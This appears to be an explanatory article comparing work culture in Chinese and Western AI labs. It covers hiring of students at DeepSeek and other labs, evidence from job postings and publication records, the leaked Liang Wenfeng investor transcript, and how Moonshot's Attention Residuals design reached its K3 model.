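# Research and work culture in Chinese and Western AI labs

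## The labs compared and how their culture is known

Nearly all of the most capable general-purpose AI models come from a dozen or so American and Chinese companies and Google DeepMind, which began in London. People in the field call these companies frontier labs. Chinese and Western labs build their models by much the same steps, but they differ in whom they hire, who chooses the research, how late people work, who gets credit for results, what may be shared outside the company, and how much people discuss the dangers of the technology.

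The comparison became a popular subject after January 2025, when the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones despite US export controls on advanced chips. Many observers tried to explain this by the way such companies work. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who toured Chinese labs in the spring of 2026, argues in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that their culture suits them to fast-following, or reproducing and improving a method soon after someone else has shown that it works. Other explanations don't depend on culture. Chinese labs have less compute (chips and machine time), a home market where businesses have rarely paid for software, and a government with its own plans for the industry, and any of these could produce habits that look like national character.

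### The labs

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made his fortune with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using computer models. In 2023 High-Flyer set up DeepSeek as a separate organisation to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, as Yu reported in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when it closed a first round of about $7 billion, according to Fan and Li (2026) in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. Liang put in 20 billion of the round's 50 billion yuan, according to Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on China. Tencent, which runs a competing lab, put in 10 billion.

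The Chinese press gives the name "AI tigers" to a handful of start-ups from the boom after ChatGPT, usually these six: Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad; Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models; MiniMax; Baichuan; StepFun; and 01.AI, the company of Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China. They rely on investors' money and, increasingly, on the stock market. Zhipu and MiniMax have already gone public, and Moonshot and StepFun have been preparing to, according to LabIndex's summary *DeepSeek Before V4*.

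The remaining Chinese labs belong to large companies with other sources of income. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has a team called Seed that makes Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, with 345 million monthly users according to China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*. Alibaba has Qwen, Tencent has Hunyuan, and Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, has MiMo. Even Meituan, a delivery company, and Ant Group, a payments company, train general-purpose models, whereas similar American firms would buy access to another company's. Lambert found that all the labs feared ByteDance as a competitor and admired DeepSeek for its research.

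The Western companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They are as varied as the Chinese ones. OpenAI and Anthropic make their money from their models, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams are part of large advertising companies, and xAI is Elon Musk's venture.

### How a model is made

To build a large language model, engineers first gather text and code, much of it from the web. They then remove duplicates and junk and split the rest into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, released in April 2026, on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to White's *Eight Days in China*.

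Researchers also have to choose the network's architecture, meaning how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it has and how signals pass between them. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, because its designers divided much of the network into blocks and route each token through a few of them. This makes such a large model affordable to run.

The next step is pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token in a passage and software adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. This repeats across the whole collection, on thousands of chips, for weeks or months. A failed run wastes a lot of money, so teams first test their ideas on a small scale. Some Chinese labs use three chips for such experiments for every one in pretraining and one in post-training, Kevin Xu reports in Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026). Xu attributes this to scarcity,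 since a lab that can do only a few big runs needs each of them to work.

A pretrained model continues text well but makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a useful one, partly by showing it good answers and increasingly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The tasks need environments to run in, such as a copy of a software project with a bug and tests that check whether the bug is fixed. Lambert had heard that American labs spend more than $10 million on a single environment. His Chinese hosts told him that their outside suppliers did rather poor work, and that researchers therefore spent a good part of their time building environments themselves.

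All of this depends on infrastructure, the software that keeps thousands of chips working on one job, restarts the job when some fail, and later serves the finished model to users at an affordable cost.

Improvements can come from any of these places. Most are small, and they interfere with one another, so a lab has to shelve good ideas by good people for the sake of the whole. Lambert bases his case for the importance of culture on this point. Cleaning data brings little fame, and he argues in Interconnects that Chinese researchers accept such work more readily, whereas an American star may fight to get a favourite method into the final model. According to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026), a translation of leaked minutes that DeepSeek has never confirmed, Liang said in May 2026 that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling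 data, which means preparing and marking examples for training.

### Job postings, insiders, reporters and surveys

Much of what outsiders know about these companies comes from similarly awkward sources. Job postings are the easiest evidence to count, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has used them to compare what the labs look for. But postings show only what a company advertises, and a lab that takes doctoral students straight from their supervisors, as Xu says several Chinese labs do, may fill many positions without advertising them.

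Interviews with insiders give more detail, but only about what the insider wants known, and a founder who talks to the press is also addressing future recruits. Liang's two long interviews with the Chinese outlet Waves, the earlier of them by Yu, are still the fullest public statement of how he thinks about DeepSeek.

Chinese business reporters, including those at LatePost, speak to current and former employees as well as founders, but rarely name the employees. Readers learn about pay disputes and resignations this way but cannot check the accounts, which may be biased by a recent leaver's grievance or a current employee's share options. The claims also become more sweeping as others repeat them. LabIndex, for example, repeats a description of DeepSeek as the only core AI lab in the world that does not overwork, but nobody has studied enough labs to know whether this is true.

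Surveys can collect anonymous answers from many people, but lab employees are hard to survey because they are few, busy and bound by confidentiality agreements. Researchers who cannot reach them tend to survey academics and students instead, whose working lives differ. Chinese respondents may also avoid answers that look political.

### Lambert's visits

Lambert is a post-training lead at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab in Seattle, according to AI Proem's *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China’s AI Labs*. He travelled in late April and early May 2026 with a group of American and British writers and researchers, several of whom also published accounts. The group spent nine days in four cities and, by Xu's estimate, talked to people from roughly 85% of the leading Chinese labs.

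Lambert stopped at Alibaba's Beijing campus on the way from the airport to the hotel and then, within 36 hours, visited Z.ai, Moonshot, Tsinghua University, Meituan, Xiaomi and 01.AI. Some meetings took place in conference rooms so formal that Xu felt like a foreign dignitary, and others over pizza or in hotel lobbies. About 30% of the group spoke Mandarin, according to a reply under Lambert's article on Interconnects. Many of the conversations were off the record, and Xu deliberately published composite impressions without naming labs, so readers often cannot tell whether a remark reflects one lab or several. The lists of labs that Lambert, Xu, White and China Chatbot published do not include Tencent's Hunyuan, StepFun or Baichuan.

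The engineers were clearly glad to discuss their work with Lambert, but the hosts also had their own reasons for welcoming the visitors. According to China Chatbot, the Beijing News quoted an unnamed source from the Chinese side who called the exchange a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. The newsletter also warns that the travellers met only a few people at each company, all of them trying to make a good impression. A reader who claimed to work at one of the labs similarly told Lambert that rivalry between Chinese labs is real and that visitors may not have seen it.

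Several accounts come from the same trip, so they are not independent observations, yet they conflict. White saw about six engineers at their desks on a holiday weekend, heard that workdays ran from ten or eleven in the morning to seven in the evening, and concluded that the story of Chinese labs winning through longer hours is a myth. Xu, on the same tour, met people working overtime through a national holiday who had probably slept on cots in the office hallway. Both may have accurately described the little they saw.

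Lambert also revised his own interpretation. He first ascribed researchers' reluctance to discuss the social effects of AI to "extreme humility". On 7 May he corrected the passage and put more weight on their upbringing and education, in a system that does not encourage debate about how to run society. He changed his explanation but not the observation, which is a good reason to trust what the travellers report having seen and heard more than their explanations of it. The American half of Lambert's comparison is based on his years in the field and on industry talk. For example, he presents the claim that internal politics wrecked Meta's Llama team as a heavy rumour.

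### The leaked Liang transcript

Around 23 July 2026, a 42-page PDF of remarks by Liang began to spread across the Chinese internet. It is the richest single source on how DeepSeek works, though an odd one. Yao (2026) examined the file that week in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* ("This 42-page PDF really is very Liang Wenfeng"). The file's heading describes an exchange with investors and gives a recording date of 20 May and a compilation date of 16 July. According to a note in the file, speech-recognition software transcribed about three hours and 44 minutes of audio, an AI system tidied the result, and nobody marked who was speaking. Yao searched for the audio and found none.

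The case for its authenticity is still fairly strong. On 18 June, five weeks before the leak, Liu's *DeepSeek Financing Story* (2026) described a four-hour online meeting in mid-May with two places for each investing institution. It quoted lines that also appear in the PDF, including a prediction that companies wanting 5% of GDP from AI will lose to companies wanting 1%, which will lose to companies wanting 0.1%. A forger could have worked from Liu's article, but Yao and later EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) report that the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily obtained a record of the meeting and that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for its contents. In late July, DeepSeek also suspended its next fundraising. People familiar with the talks told Fan and Li that one cause was Liang's frustration over online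 reports of his comments to investors.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made his remarks about overtime to investors, although journalists have disagreed about the audience. In the edited copy of the text from the Chinese finance site Gelonghui, Liang opens by welcoming the investors, and the host later asks them not to pass on figures such as the number of chips. Chinese reports, such as iFeng's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), also describe a meeting with investors, as does ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. The remarks reached English-language readers partly through Royle's Fortune article, *Despite China’s 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don’t* (2026), and through The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s founder says his workers have no KPIs and no overtime*, which describes Liang as addressing his staff.

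The audience affects how far to believe Liang. He wanted the investors' money, and unlike employees, they could not check his claim that staff seldom work late against their own week. By Liu's account, DeepSeek had mostly chosen its investors by then, so Liang was under less pressure to impress them, though still some. Some passages also make the company look less appealing to investors. Yao notes that on page 34 Liang admits that parts of the company now need a stricter hierarchy.

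The exact wording is less reliable than the gist. An editor must have added the speakers' names in the Gelonghui copy, because the original had none. In The Low Down's translation, an investor asks about a coding agent at the "MILES/office level", and a note describes MILES as DeepSeek's own training software. The investor probably meant Mythos and Opus, two Anthropic models whose names the transcription software misheard.

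### Labs and countries

Whether or not the transcript is genuine, it describes only one company, and Chinese labs differ a good deal. Interconnected reports that some have decided models above a trillion parameters are too big to release openly, while others see releasing one as a basic requirement. ByteDance's Seed keeps its best work closed. Some labs try to look like Silicon Valley companies, while others greet visitors with a showroom suited to party officials. White writes that Chinese labs celebrate the team over the individual, but also describes two teams inside one company that raced each other on the same problem and refused to share results.

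A difference between two labs may not reflect a difference between their countries. DeepSeek and Google DeepMind, for example, differ in size, age, ownership and chip supply as well as nationality. A national difference should appear in most of the Chinese labs and be absent from most of the Western ones, and it should remain when start-ups are compared with start-ups and corporate units with corporate units. The role of students does not divide the labs cleanly by country. Lambert says that Chinese labs let students work on their main models while OpenAI and Anthropic offer no internships, but he adds that the Chinese arrangement reminds him of his own institute in Seattle.

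## Hiring students and new graduates

Chinese labs can put students on their main models partly because many arrive with a good deal of practice. The best-documented source of them is the lab of Tang Jie, a computer science professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing who co-founded Zhipu.

### From a Tsinghua lab to two start-ups

Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot, joined Tang's lab as a second-year undergraduate. 凤凰网科技's *11年前清华一场答辩刷屏* (2026) recounts a scholarship hearing in November 2014, where Tang said Yang had become central to the team within weeks and had published three first-author papers at leading conferences within about a year. The lab worked on data mining. Yang noticed that the processing was slow and devised a parallel algorithm that was dozens of times faster, which Tencent and Huawei adopted.

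A former master's student told the Wall Street Journal that researchers in the lab sometimes stayed until 3 a.m. to finish experiments, and that the group knew how to make money from its work. In 2018 the government cleared the way for researchers at state universities to start companies, and the next year Tang spun Zhipu out of the lab. Yang took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, came back to help with Tang's research, and then founded Moonshot. Zhipu and Moonshot, two of the six AI tigers, both have roots in Tang's group. Two other former Tsinghua researchers founded model companies in Shanghai. One of them graduated from the "Yao class", an elite programme that the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao set up at Tsinghua in 2005.

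Tang still teaches. In September 2026, students filled a 112-seat room for the first lecture of his 16-week machine learning course, where he warned that the heavy homework would drive some of them away, as 快科技's *智谱AI创始人唐杰在清华开讲AI前沿课* (2026) reported. The assignments cover, on a small scale, nearly every step a lab goes through to make a model. Students write a tokenizer and a network from scratch, train a model of about 100 million parameters, clean raw text, measure how performance grows with scale, compare post-training methods on the same base model, and build an environment for training an agent.

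### Internships on the main model

The usual next step is an internship. Interconnected reports that the doctoral students Kevin Xu met on the 2026 tour were interning at labs for one or even two years, with the same access to data, compute and internal systems as permanent staff. They proposed ideas and ran experiments. The average age was in the mid-twenties, and most had studied only in China.

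When Xu's group asked the labs why they rely on students, the labs said they doubted that professors, or people with long careers in older branches of AI, would be much help in a field this new. More than one lab said that looking for ideas at academic conferences had lately been a waste of time, because papers take so long to get through review. Supervisors also benefit, because no university has enough chips for an ambitious student to test ideas on large models. A professor who lends a student to a company gets research the university could not have paid for, and the lab usually lets the student publish it jointly with the university.

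Yuan Jingyang, a doctoral student at Peking University, was an intern at DeepSeek and became first author of *Native Sparse Attention*, a paper on letting a model process long texts with less computation by attending to selected parts of them. According to *华为天才少年与DeepSeek冲突背后，梁文锋的人才观是什么？*, from the Chinese business site 钛媒体, Liang Wenfeng was the corresponding author and the paper won a best paper award in 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), on the company's flagship model, lists Yuan among its research and engineering authors.

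American labs offer students much less. Lambert writes in Interconnects that OpenAI, Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor offer no internships. Google offers some connected with its Gemini models, but he says students worry about being kept away from real work. There are other ways in besides internships. OpenAI has run a paid residency for people new to AI research, and Anthropic a fellowship whose members mostly experiment on public models. Neither routinely puts a second-year doctoral student on the next flagship model for 18 months. Lambert doesn't explain why, but presumably a lab that can hire almost anyone and worries about leaks sees little reason to show its main model to someone who will soon return to a university.

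### Years of experience in job postings

Travellers' impressions can't show how common it is for Chinese labs to hire people with little experience, but job postings give some indication. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, compared the postings that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba had up on 23 June 2026 with postings from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. For technical jobs, the Chinese companies asked for an average of at least 1.6 years of experience, while the American labs, including Google DeepMind, asked for 5.5.

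The gap is large, but its size depends on how Wu and colleagues coded the postings. Where a posting gave a range, they took the lower end, and they counted every campus recruitment posting as requiring zero years. Chinese companies use campus recruitment to hire students and new graduates, separately from experienced staff. When the researchers kept only postings with a stated figure, the Chinese average rose to 3.4 years and the American average stayed at 5.5.

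If the postings with a figure average 3.4 years and the full set averages 1.6, then only about 47% of the set has a figure, and the researchers counted the other 53% as zero. The study's notes are inconsistent about which postings were counted this way. According to one note, every posting without a stated requirement counted as zero. According to the other, only campus postings without one did, and the researchers excluded the others.

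The second description seems more likely, since the chart of averages covers only 1,258 postings from all ten companies, fewer than the Chinese total alone. But campus postings were only about 20% of the Chinese engineering jobs, so if they supplied all the zeros, they are heavily overrepresented in the 1.6 average. If the first description is right, the average counts postings that state no experience requirement as open to beginners, which they may not be. Either way, 1.6 is a poor estimate of what a typical Chinese posting requires. The 3.4 figure is safer, but it covers only jobs for experienced workers and leaves out the campus recruiting that makes Chinese hiring distinctive.

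The postings could also understate how many beginners the Chinese labs take on. Seconded students may not appear in them, and one campus posting may bring in many graduates, while a posting for a senior engineer usually fills one position. DeepSeek, the lab best known for hiring young people, had only 47 postings in the collection.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to institutions. The Chinese government urges universities to treat campus recruitment as the main route into work for graduates, and the Ministry of Education runs regular campaigns that aim, among other things, to give every graduate looking for a job at least five openings. Founders have willingly taken part in campus recruitment, and ByteDance runs the Top Seed programme for current students and recent graduates. The job postings also cluster near universities. Of those that name a place, 93% list Beijing,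 Hangzhou or Shanghai, and the researchers suggest that companies settle there partly to be close to graduates.

They add that this kind of hiring might be illegal in the United States, and cite official guidance on equal employment opportunity. Federal law protects workers aged 40 and over from age discrimination, and an advertisement restricted to recent graduates can violate it. This can only be a small part of the explanation, though, because American software companies recruit at universities every year and the law doesn't require employers to ask for experience. The labs' wealth seems at least as important, since they can afford to hire people whom rivals have already trained.

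### Who works at DeepSeek

In 2023, Liang told Waves that new graduates and people one or two years out of university held most of DeepSeek's core technical jobs. In his second Waves interview, in July 2024, he said that nobody on the team behind the V2 model had come back from overseas. He described the staff as new graduates of top universities, interns in the fourth or fifth year of their doctorates, and some people a few years out of university.

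Two studies have checked this kind of statement against publication records. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, looked up the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and found affiliations for 201. Of these, 111 (55%) had only ever had Chinese affiliations, and 49 had at some point had an American one, in most cases for a single year. A Hoover Institution update (2026) covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 53.5% had only ever had Chinese ones, and 80 had an American link.

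Taken at face value, the first study contradicts Liang. It identifies a "Key Team" of 31 people who worked on all five papers, including the V2 paper. Of the 28 for whom there was data, half had spent part of their careers outside China. Liang may have meant people who returned from a foreign degree or job, not those who once spent a year on an exchange. The catalogue is also unreliable. The American institutions it attaches to DeepSeek's authors include Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and Zero to Three, a charity for infants. It also records Liang as moving back and forth between China and the United States, although he studied in Hangzhou and built his companies there. Many Chinese names look identical in Latin letters, so the catalogue most likely sometimes merged several people into one. In the update, the Key Team still had 31 people, but the number with purely Chinese careers fell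 from 14 to ten. People building V4 in China are unlikely to have gained foreign experience in the meantime.

Such mistakes mostly add affiliations that a person never had, so the true share of DeepSeek researchers trained only in China is probably higher than 55%. Liang was probably closer to the truth than the Key Team figures suggest.

Zegart and Johnston also argue that DeepSeek's staff were not so inexperienced. The median DeepSeek author had an h-index of 7, meaning seven papers each cited at least seven times, while the median author credited on OpenAI's o1 model had an h-index of 6. The DeepSeek figure would be too high if the catalogue merged the records of people who share a name, or if the 11 authors it doesn't list were mostly beginners. Even so, OpenAI's median author also had few publications, 16 against 24 at DeepSeek, so the staff of the two labs may differ less than the job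 postings imply. An h-index doesn't measure years of engineering work, however, and the American staff may have more of it.

DeepSeek draws on universities and institutes beyond Tsinghua. In the 2025 study, 53 authors had a link to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes, 21 to Peking University, and 16 to Tsinghua.

### Returnees

DeepSeek's home-grown staff became a point of pride in China just as more researchers trained abroad seemed to be coming home. Tencent hired two Tsinghua graduates who had worked at OpenAI, according to To Vima, and ByteDance brought back a Google researcher and built a powerful video generator within a year. One researcher who had studied at MIT, and whose wife lived far away, joined Zhipu and said on a podcast that the marriage was the reason for returning. 凤凰网's *彭博社：中国人才不再迷恋美国，AI天才们正成群结队回家* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg article, includes this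 story and lists other attractions. Shenzhen offers qualifying founders who return up to a million yuan (about $150,000), and a district of Beijing offers them housing and offices. One founder with a Harvard MBA said that investors in China give a foreign CV more weight than it would ever have in Silicon Valley.

The same article reports that 570,600 Chinese students went abroad in 2025 and 535,600 came back. These figures cover every subject and level of study, and most of the people who came back in 2025 had left in earlier years, so the figures show little about AI researchers.

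More careful counts give mixed evidence. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment study by Matt Sheehan and a colleague followed up on 100 Chinese researchers who were at American institutions when they published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. KrASIA reports that 87 were still in the US in 2025, ten were in China and three had gone elsewhere. Sheehan called the result "honestly quite surprising". But Carnegie China found that 40.6% of top AI researchers worked in China in 2025, up from 27.1% three years earlier, while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

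Both findings can be true. The first study follows people who already had positions in America in 2019, and they have mostly stayed. It leaves out people who finished American doctorates more recently and returned to China, as well as those who never left. The Information's summary attributes the second result to a growing preference for staying in China. There are probably more returnees than before, but the larger change is that strong Chinese students no longer have to go abroad to do leading work.

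Chinese labs recruit very few foreigners. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the US in 2025, only one researcher had moved the other way, to China, according to *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers*, a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times (2026). Beijing has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous grants, but language is an obstacle. The DeepSeek team that builds coding agents accepts applicants of any nationality if they can work in Chinese, 钛媒体 reports.

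Returnees may matter more than their number suggests, because they often lead teams of people who never left, as Yang does. The evidence that returnees improve their colleagues' work comes from science in general. SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a brief from a Stanford research centre on China's economy, estimates that one additional returnee at a typical Chinese institution is associated with a 17% gain in the research quality of local scientists who had never worked with a returnee or an international co-author. The link is weaker among all local scientists. The researchers adjusted for how strong an institution already was, but the figure is still a correlation, and good institutions attract returnees.

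### What newcomers gain and what they lack

In 2023, Liang explained why he preferred inexperienced people. He said that experienced people tell you immediately how something should be done, whereas inexperienced people try different approaches until they find one that suits the present situation. Lambert heard a similar explanation from the labs. Within a few years, the central problem in building language models has moved from scaling up networks like V4-Pro, which use only some of their parameters for each token, to reinforcement learning, and then to agents that carry out long tasks. Each shift made some hard-won knowledge obsolete and required people to learn a lot quickly, which students are used to doing. One Chinese scientist told Lambert that newcomers adapt faster because they didn't live through the field's earlier periods of enthusiasm.

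This is plausible but untested, since nobody has compared similar teams of younger and older researchers with the same compute. The rough evidence from whole companies doesn't favour youth, since the labs that ask for 5.5 years' experience still make the strongest models, though they also have far more chips. Chinese labs had good reasons to hire students in any case. Until recently few people in China had trained a large model, and the big American companies had hired many of the people with the most relevant experience.

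Some of these recruits also had research experience, even though they had no job history. Yang had three first-author papers before graduating. New graduates who applied to DeepSeek told 钛媒体 that they went through more than six rounds of interviews, in which they wrote code on the spot, reproduced published results and answered questions about their own papers until they ran out of answers. A lab that selects this strictly may owe its results to the selection and not to its recruits' lack of work experience.

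Students and new graduates lack some kinds of experience. Few doctoral students have kept a service running for millions of users, and DeepSeek, whose servers often went down, has been advertising for conventional server engineers and software testers. Most new hires have not managed anyone either, and the people above them are often only slightly older. *The Thirty-Something Coup* (Zhou, 2026) presents a translated LatePost article about technologists of around thirty who now run AI work at Moonshot, Xiaomi and elsewhere, and who reject management even though they need it. The reader who told Lambert about rivalry between the labs also doubted that engineering skill alone equips people to take responsibility for a superintelligent system.

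A company that trains its own experts also has to keep them. The V4 paper marks ten of its nearly 300 research and engineering authors as having left. Four of the 31 people in Zegart and Johnston's Key Team left between late 2025 and mid-2026: Guo Daya, Wang Bingxuan, Ruan Chong and Luo Fuli.

DeepSeek's requirements have begun to change. In June 2026, nine days after its funding arrived, the company announced that it wanted to at least double the size of every department, and it opened all 33 types of job to interns. But a recruiter who had worked for DeepSeek said that many jobs now called for depth in one area, whereas a strong CV had been enough a year earlier. The company has split its general deep learning researcher job into at least four specialisms. A new position, researcher on the coding-agent team, requires at least two years of research experience and a paper at a top conference.

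## How small, flat teams decide what to research: DeepSeek and Moonshot

A company that hires people straight from university and puts few managers over them has to decide what they work on without relying mainly on managers. People still have to propose ideas, get chips to test them, turn one person's experiment into a team project, and stop projects when necessary. Managers make most of these decisions in a conventional research department, while researchers in a flat organization can start projects and obtain compute without a chain of approval. Their ideas grow mainly by attracting colleagues.

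This freedom ends when experiments get expensive. A researcher can test many ideas on a few chips, but a flagship model needs thousands, so even the most loosely managed lab has to choose which ideas go into its largest runs. In September 2026 Luo Fuli, the former DeepSeek researcher who leads Xiaomi's model team, livestreamed the dashboard for two reinforcement learning runs. At the rates shown, the two runs together cost $30,800 an hour, or roughly $740,000 a day, according to LatePost.

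### Assigned work and free time at DeepSeek

In July 2024 Liang Wenfeng told Waves that DeepSeek worked entirely from the bottom up. Managers didn't divide up the work in advance, he said in the passage Yao quotes. People brought their own ideas, and anyone who ran into a problem pulled colleagues into a discussion. Once an idea showed promise, the company moved resources to it from the top down. Liang also said that anyone could use the training cluster's chips at any time without approval. Multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving design, began as one young researcher's interest, and the company formed a team that spent months making it work.

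By May 2026 Liang's account had changed. In the leaked transcript of the investor meeting, he says some people think DeepSeek runs from the top down and others think it runs from the bottom up, and that both are right. The top-down part is what he calls proper work, such as getting a model ready for release. According to iFeng's selection of his remarks, he hopes this takes up no more than half of anyone's time. In the other half, people study whatever they think is important, with no conditions set in advance. There are no KPIs, the numerical targets by which many Chinese companies judge their workers.

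Liang described the half as a hope. Royle quotes him correctly but also writes that employees are told what to do for only half of their workday, which makes it sound like a rule. Nobody outside the company has measured how the staff spend their time, and the assigned share presumably rises before a release. Liang said that half of the core researchers did data labelling, which few people would choose to do in their unassigned time.

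In 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), another selection from the transcript, Liang explains to the investors why the company can give researchers free time. He says that research on chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, took ideas but very few chips. Anybody could try it, though he didn't know whether talent or something else decided who found anything. If he is right, open access to the cluster uses little of the company's computing. It may use more as research moves to agents, whose long tasks need far more computing per attempt. Liang seems aware that compute limits what people can try. According to the business site Huxiu's summary of the transcript, he said that any gap in talent between China and the US comes from Chinese researchers having fewer chances to experiment.

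The free half also falls within a narrow programme. Liang told the investors that DeepSeek works only on what he considers the main line to AGI, which was chain of thought in 2025 and agents in 2026, with continual learning, where a model goes on learning after its release, coming next. He ruled out work on 3D and video generation, and he treats models' false statements as a product problem that the company will address but not prioritise. DeepSeek's researchers therefore have a lot of choice about how to approach a question, but much less say in which questions eventually get the company's big training runs. A Western lab with a dozen product lines might well offer a wider range of topics but far more supervision.

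Liang says he doesn't decide everything alone and that his authority in the company depends on consensus. This leaves out much of how DeepSeek stops a project. Neither interview nor transcript includes a case in which he and the researchers disagreed and one side had to give way.

DeepSeek has also outgrown the 2024 description. The V4 paper lists nearly 300 research and engineering authors, which is only a rough guide to headcount because it leaves out people who do other work. That is still a large group to run by conversation, and DeepSeek plans to at least double every department. The stricter hierarchy that Liang conceded to the investors was already being introduced in some departments in May. He said many things couldn't move forward without it, but that research would stay loosely organized.

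### Attention Residuals at Moonshot

LatePost's article on young technologists in Chinese AI, which Zhou translated, follows one idea at Moonshot from a researcher's reading to the company's flagship model. The researcher, Su Jianlin, published a memoir of the work in March 2026. Together, the article and memoir show where each decision was made.

Su lives in Guangzhou and works remotely with colleagues in Beijing. Around the Chinese New Year holiday in February 2026, he got an idea from a DeepSeek paper about how information passes between a model's layers.

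A language model sends each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an adjustment, and a residual connection adds the adjustment to a running total, which becomes the input to the next layer. Every adjustment has the same weight in that total. In a deep network this dilutes the contribution of any single layer, and a late layer has no way of picking out the earlier result that would help it most. Su proposed giving every layer its own weights over everything that came before, so that the input to layer $l$ becomes

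$$h_l = \alpha_0 v_0 + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_{l-1} v_{l-1}$$

Here $v_0$ is the token's starting representation, the other $v$'s are the outputs of the earlier layers, and the $\alpha$'s are positive weights that add up to 1. The model computes the weights by comparing a learned vector for layer $l$ with each earlier output, giving more weight to closer matches. Models have long used a mechanism called attention to weigh the words of a text in much the same way. One researcher described the new method to LatePost as attention turned by 90 degrees.

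Su wrote a simple version, which worked well, and posted the results in an internal chat group. Two colleagues, Zhang Yu and Chen Guangyu, joined him to test it on larger models. Zhang had come to Moonshot a year earlier, after researching efficient architectures as a doctoral student at Soochow University. Chen was 17 and still in high school. The three tried more complicated designs, but most did worse than the simple one. Neither account mentions anyone asking a manager for permission up to this point.

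Then they had to find out whether the method would work in a model with trillions of parameters. The engineers who run finished models for users thought it would, partly because Su had given each layer a fixed vector. Su had done this because it was quick to try, but it also let the software compute much of the weighting ahead of time. The training engineers said no. A model this large is spread over many groups of chips, and each group normally passes on only the running total. With Su's method, each group would have to store and pass on the output of every earlier layer, which would take more memory and communication than Moonshot could spare. 苏 (2026) explains the refusal in *Attention Residuals Memoirs*: "To put it bluntly, we are poor."

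The infrastructure team asked for a design that needed less communication. The researchers first tried letting each layer use only the outputs of the most recent layers, but this worked less well than ordinary residual connections. Su explains that ordinary residual connections add up all the layers equally, and a replacement has to be able to do at least that, which a design that drops some layers can't. It was therefore better to compress the earlier outputs than to discard any. Zhang and Chen proposed dividing the layers into blocks, adding up the outputs within each block in the old way, and applying the learned weights only to the block totals. About eight blocks preserved most of the benefit. LatePost says the two came up with this in almost a single night, though it came after the failed first attempt.

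The Kimi Team's paper, *Attention Residuals* (2026), reports that a model with the block design does as well as an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times the compute. Su calls this a 25% gain, and LatePost calls it a gain of about 20% in training efficiency. The two figures are compatible, since a model that needs 1 unit of compute instead of 1.25 uses 20% less. Raschka, in a piece also titled *Attention Residuals*, puts the training overhead at about 4%, which brings the net saving down to around 17%, and describes the improvements as consistent but modest. Even a modest saving is worth a lot of money on a run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks.

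By March, Moonshot was four months from the expected release of its next flagship, K3. The company had planned the schedule backwards from the delivery date. Training was about to begin, but the new design still needed testing. The training, inference and infrastructure teams all backed the design. Yang Zhilin, the founder, agreed to delay training for an idea that was about a month old rather than start on time with the old architecture.

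He had decent evidence, but it came from much smaller models. The largest in the paper has 48 billion parameters, and K3 has 2.8 trillion, almost 60 times as many. The advantage was steady across the sizes the paper tested, so it was reasonable to expect it to hold for K3. If it hadn't, the team could have wasted an expensive run.

Moonshot published the method on 16 March, with Su, Zhang and Chen as joint first authors, and released K3 on 16 July. LatePost doesn't give the length of the delay, but K3 came out about when the company had originally expected, so either the wait was short or the teams made up the time later. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) lists attention across depth among the core techniques of the finished model. At its release, K3 ranked third on the intelligence index of the testing company Artificial Analysis (许, 2026,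 *最像DeepSeek的Kimi K3，没有复制关键一击*). It is impossible to say how much Attention Residuals contributed to that ranking, because K3 also had other new components and was much larger than its predecessors.

Su's memoir, published three days after the paper, says everyone pushed to get the method into the main model but doesn't mention Yang or the schedule. The story of the delay therefore depends on LatePost, which reported it in October, when K3 was already a success. Nobody has published an account of an equally promising idea that Yang rejected, or of one he accepted and regretted.

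### When researchers disagree about direction

At Moonshot, everyone involved ended up wanting the same thing. Zhipu had a harder decision to make in early 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 had made it look slow. Around the Chinese New Year, Tang Jie called together about a dozen of his core technical staff. These meetings had no fixed schedule, and someone at the company told LatePost that Tang called them when he was anxious about direction.

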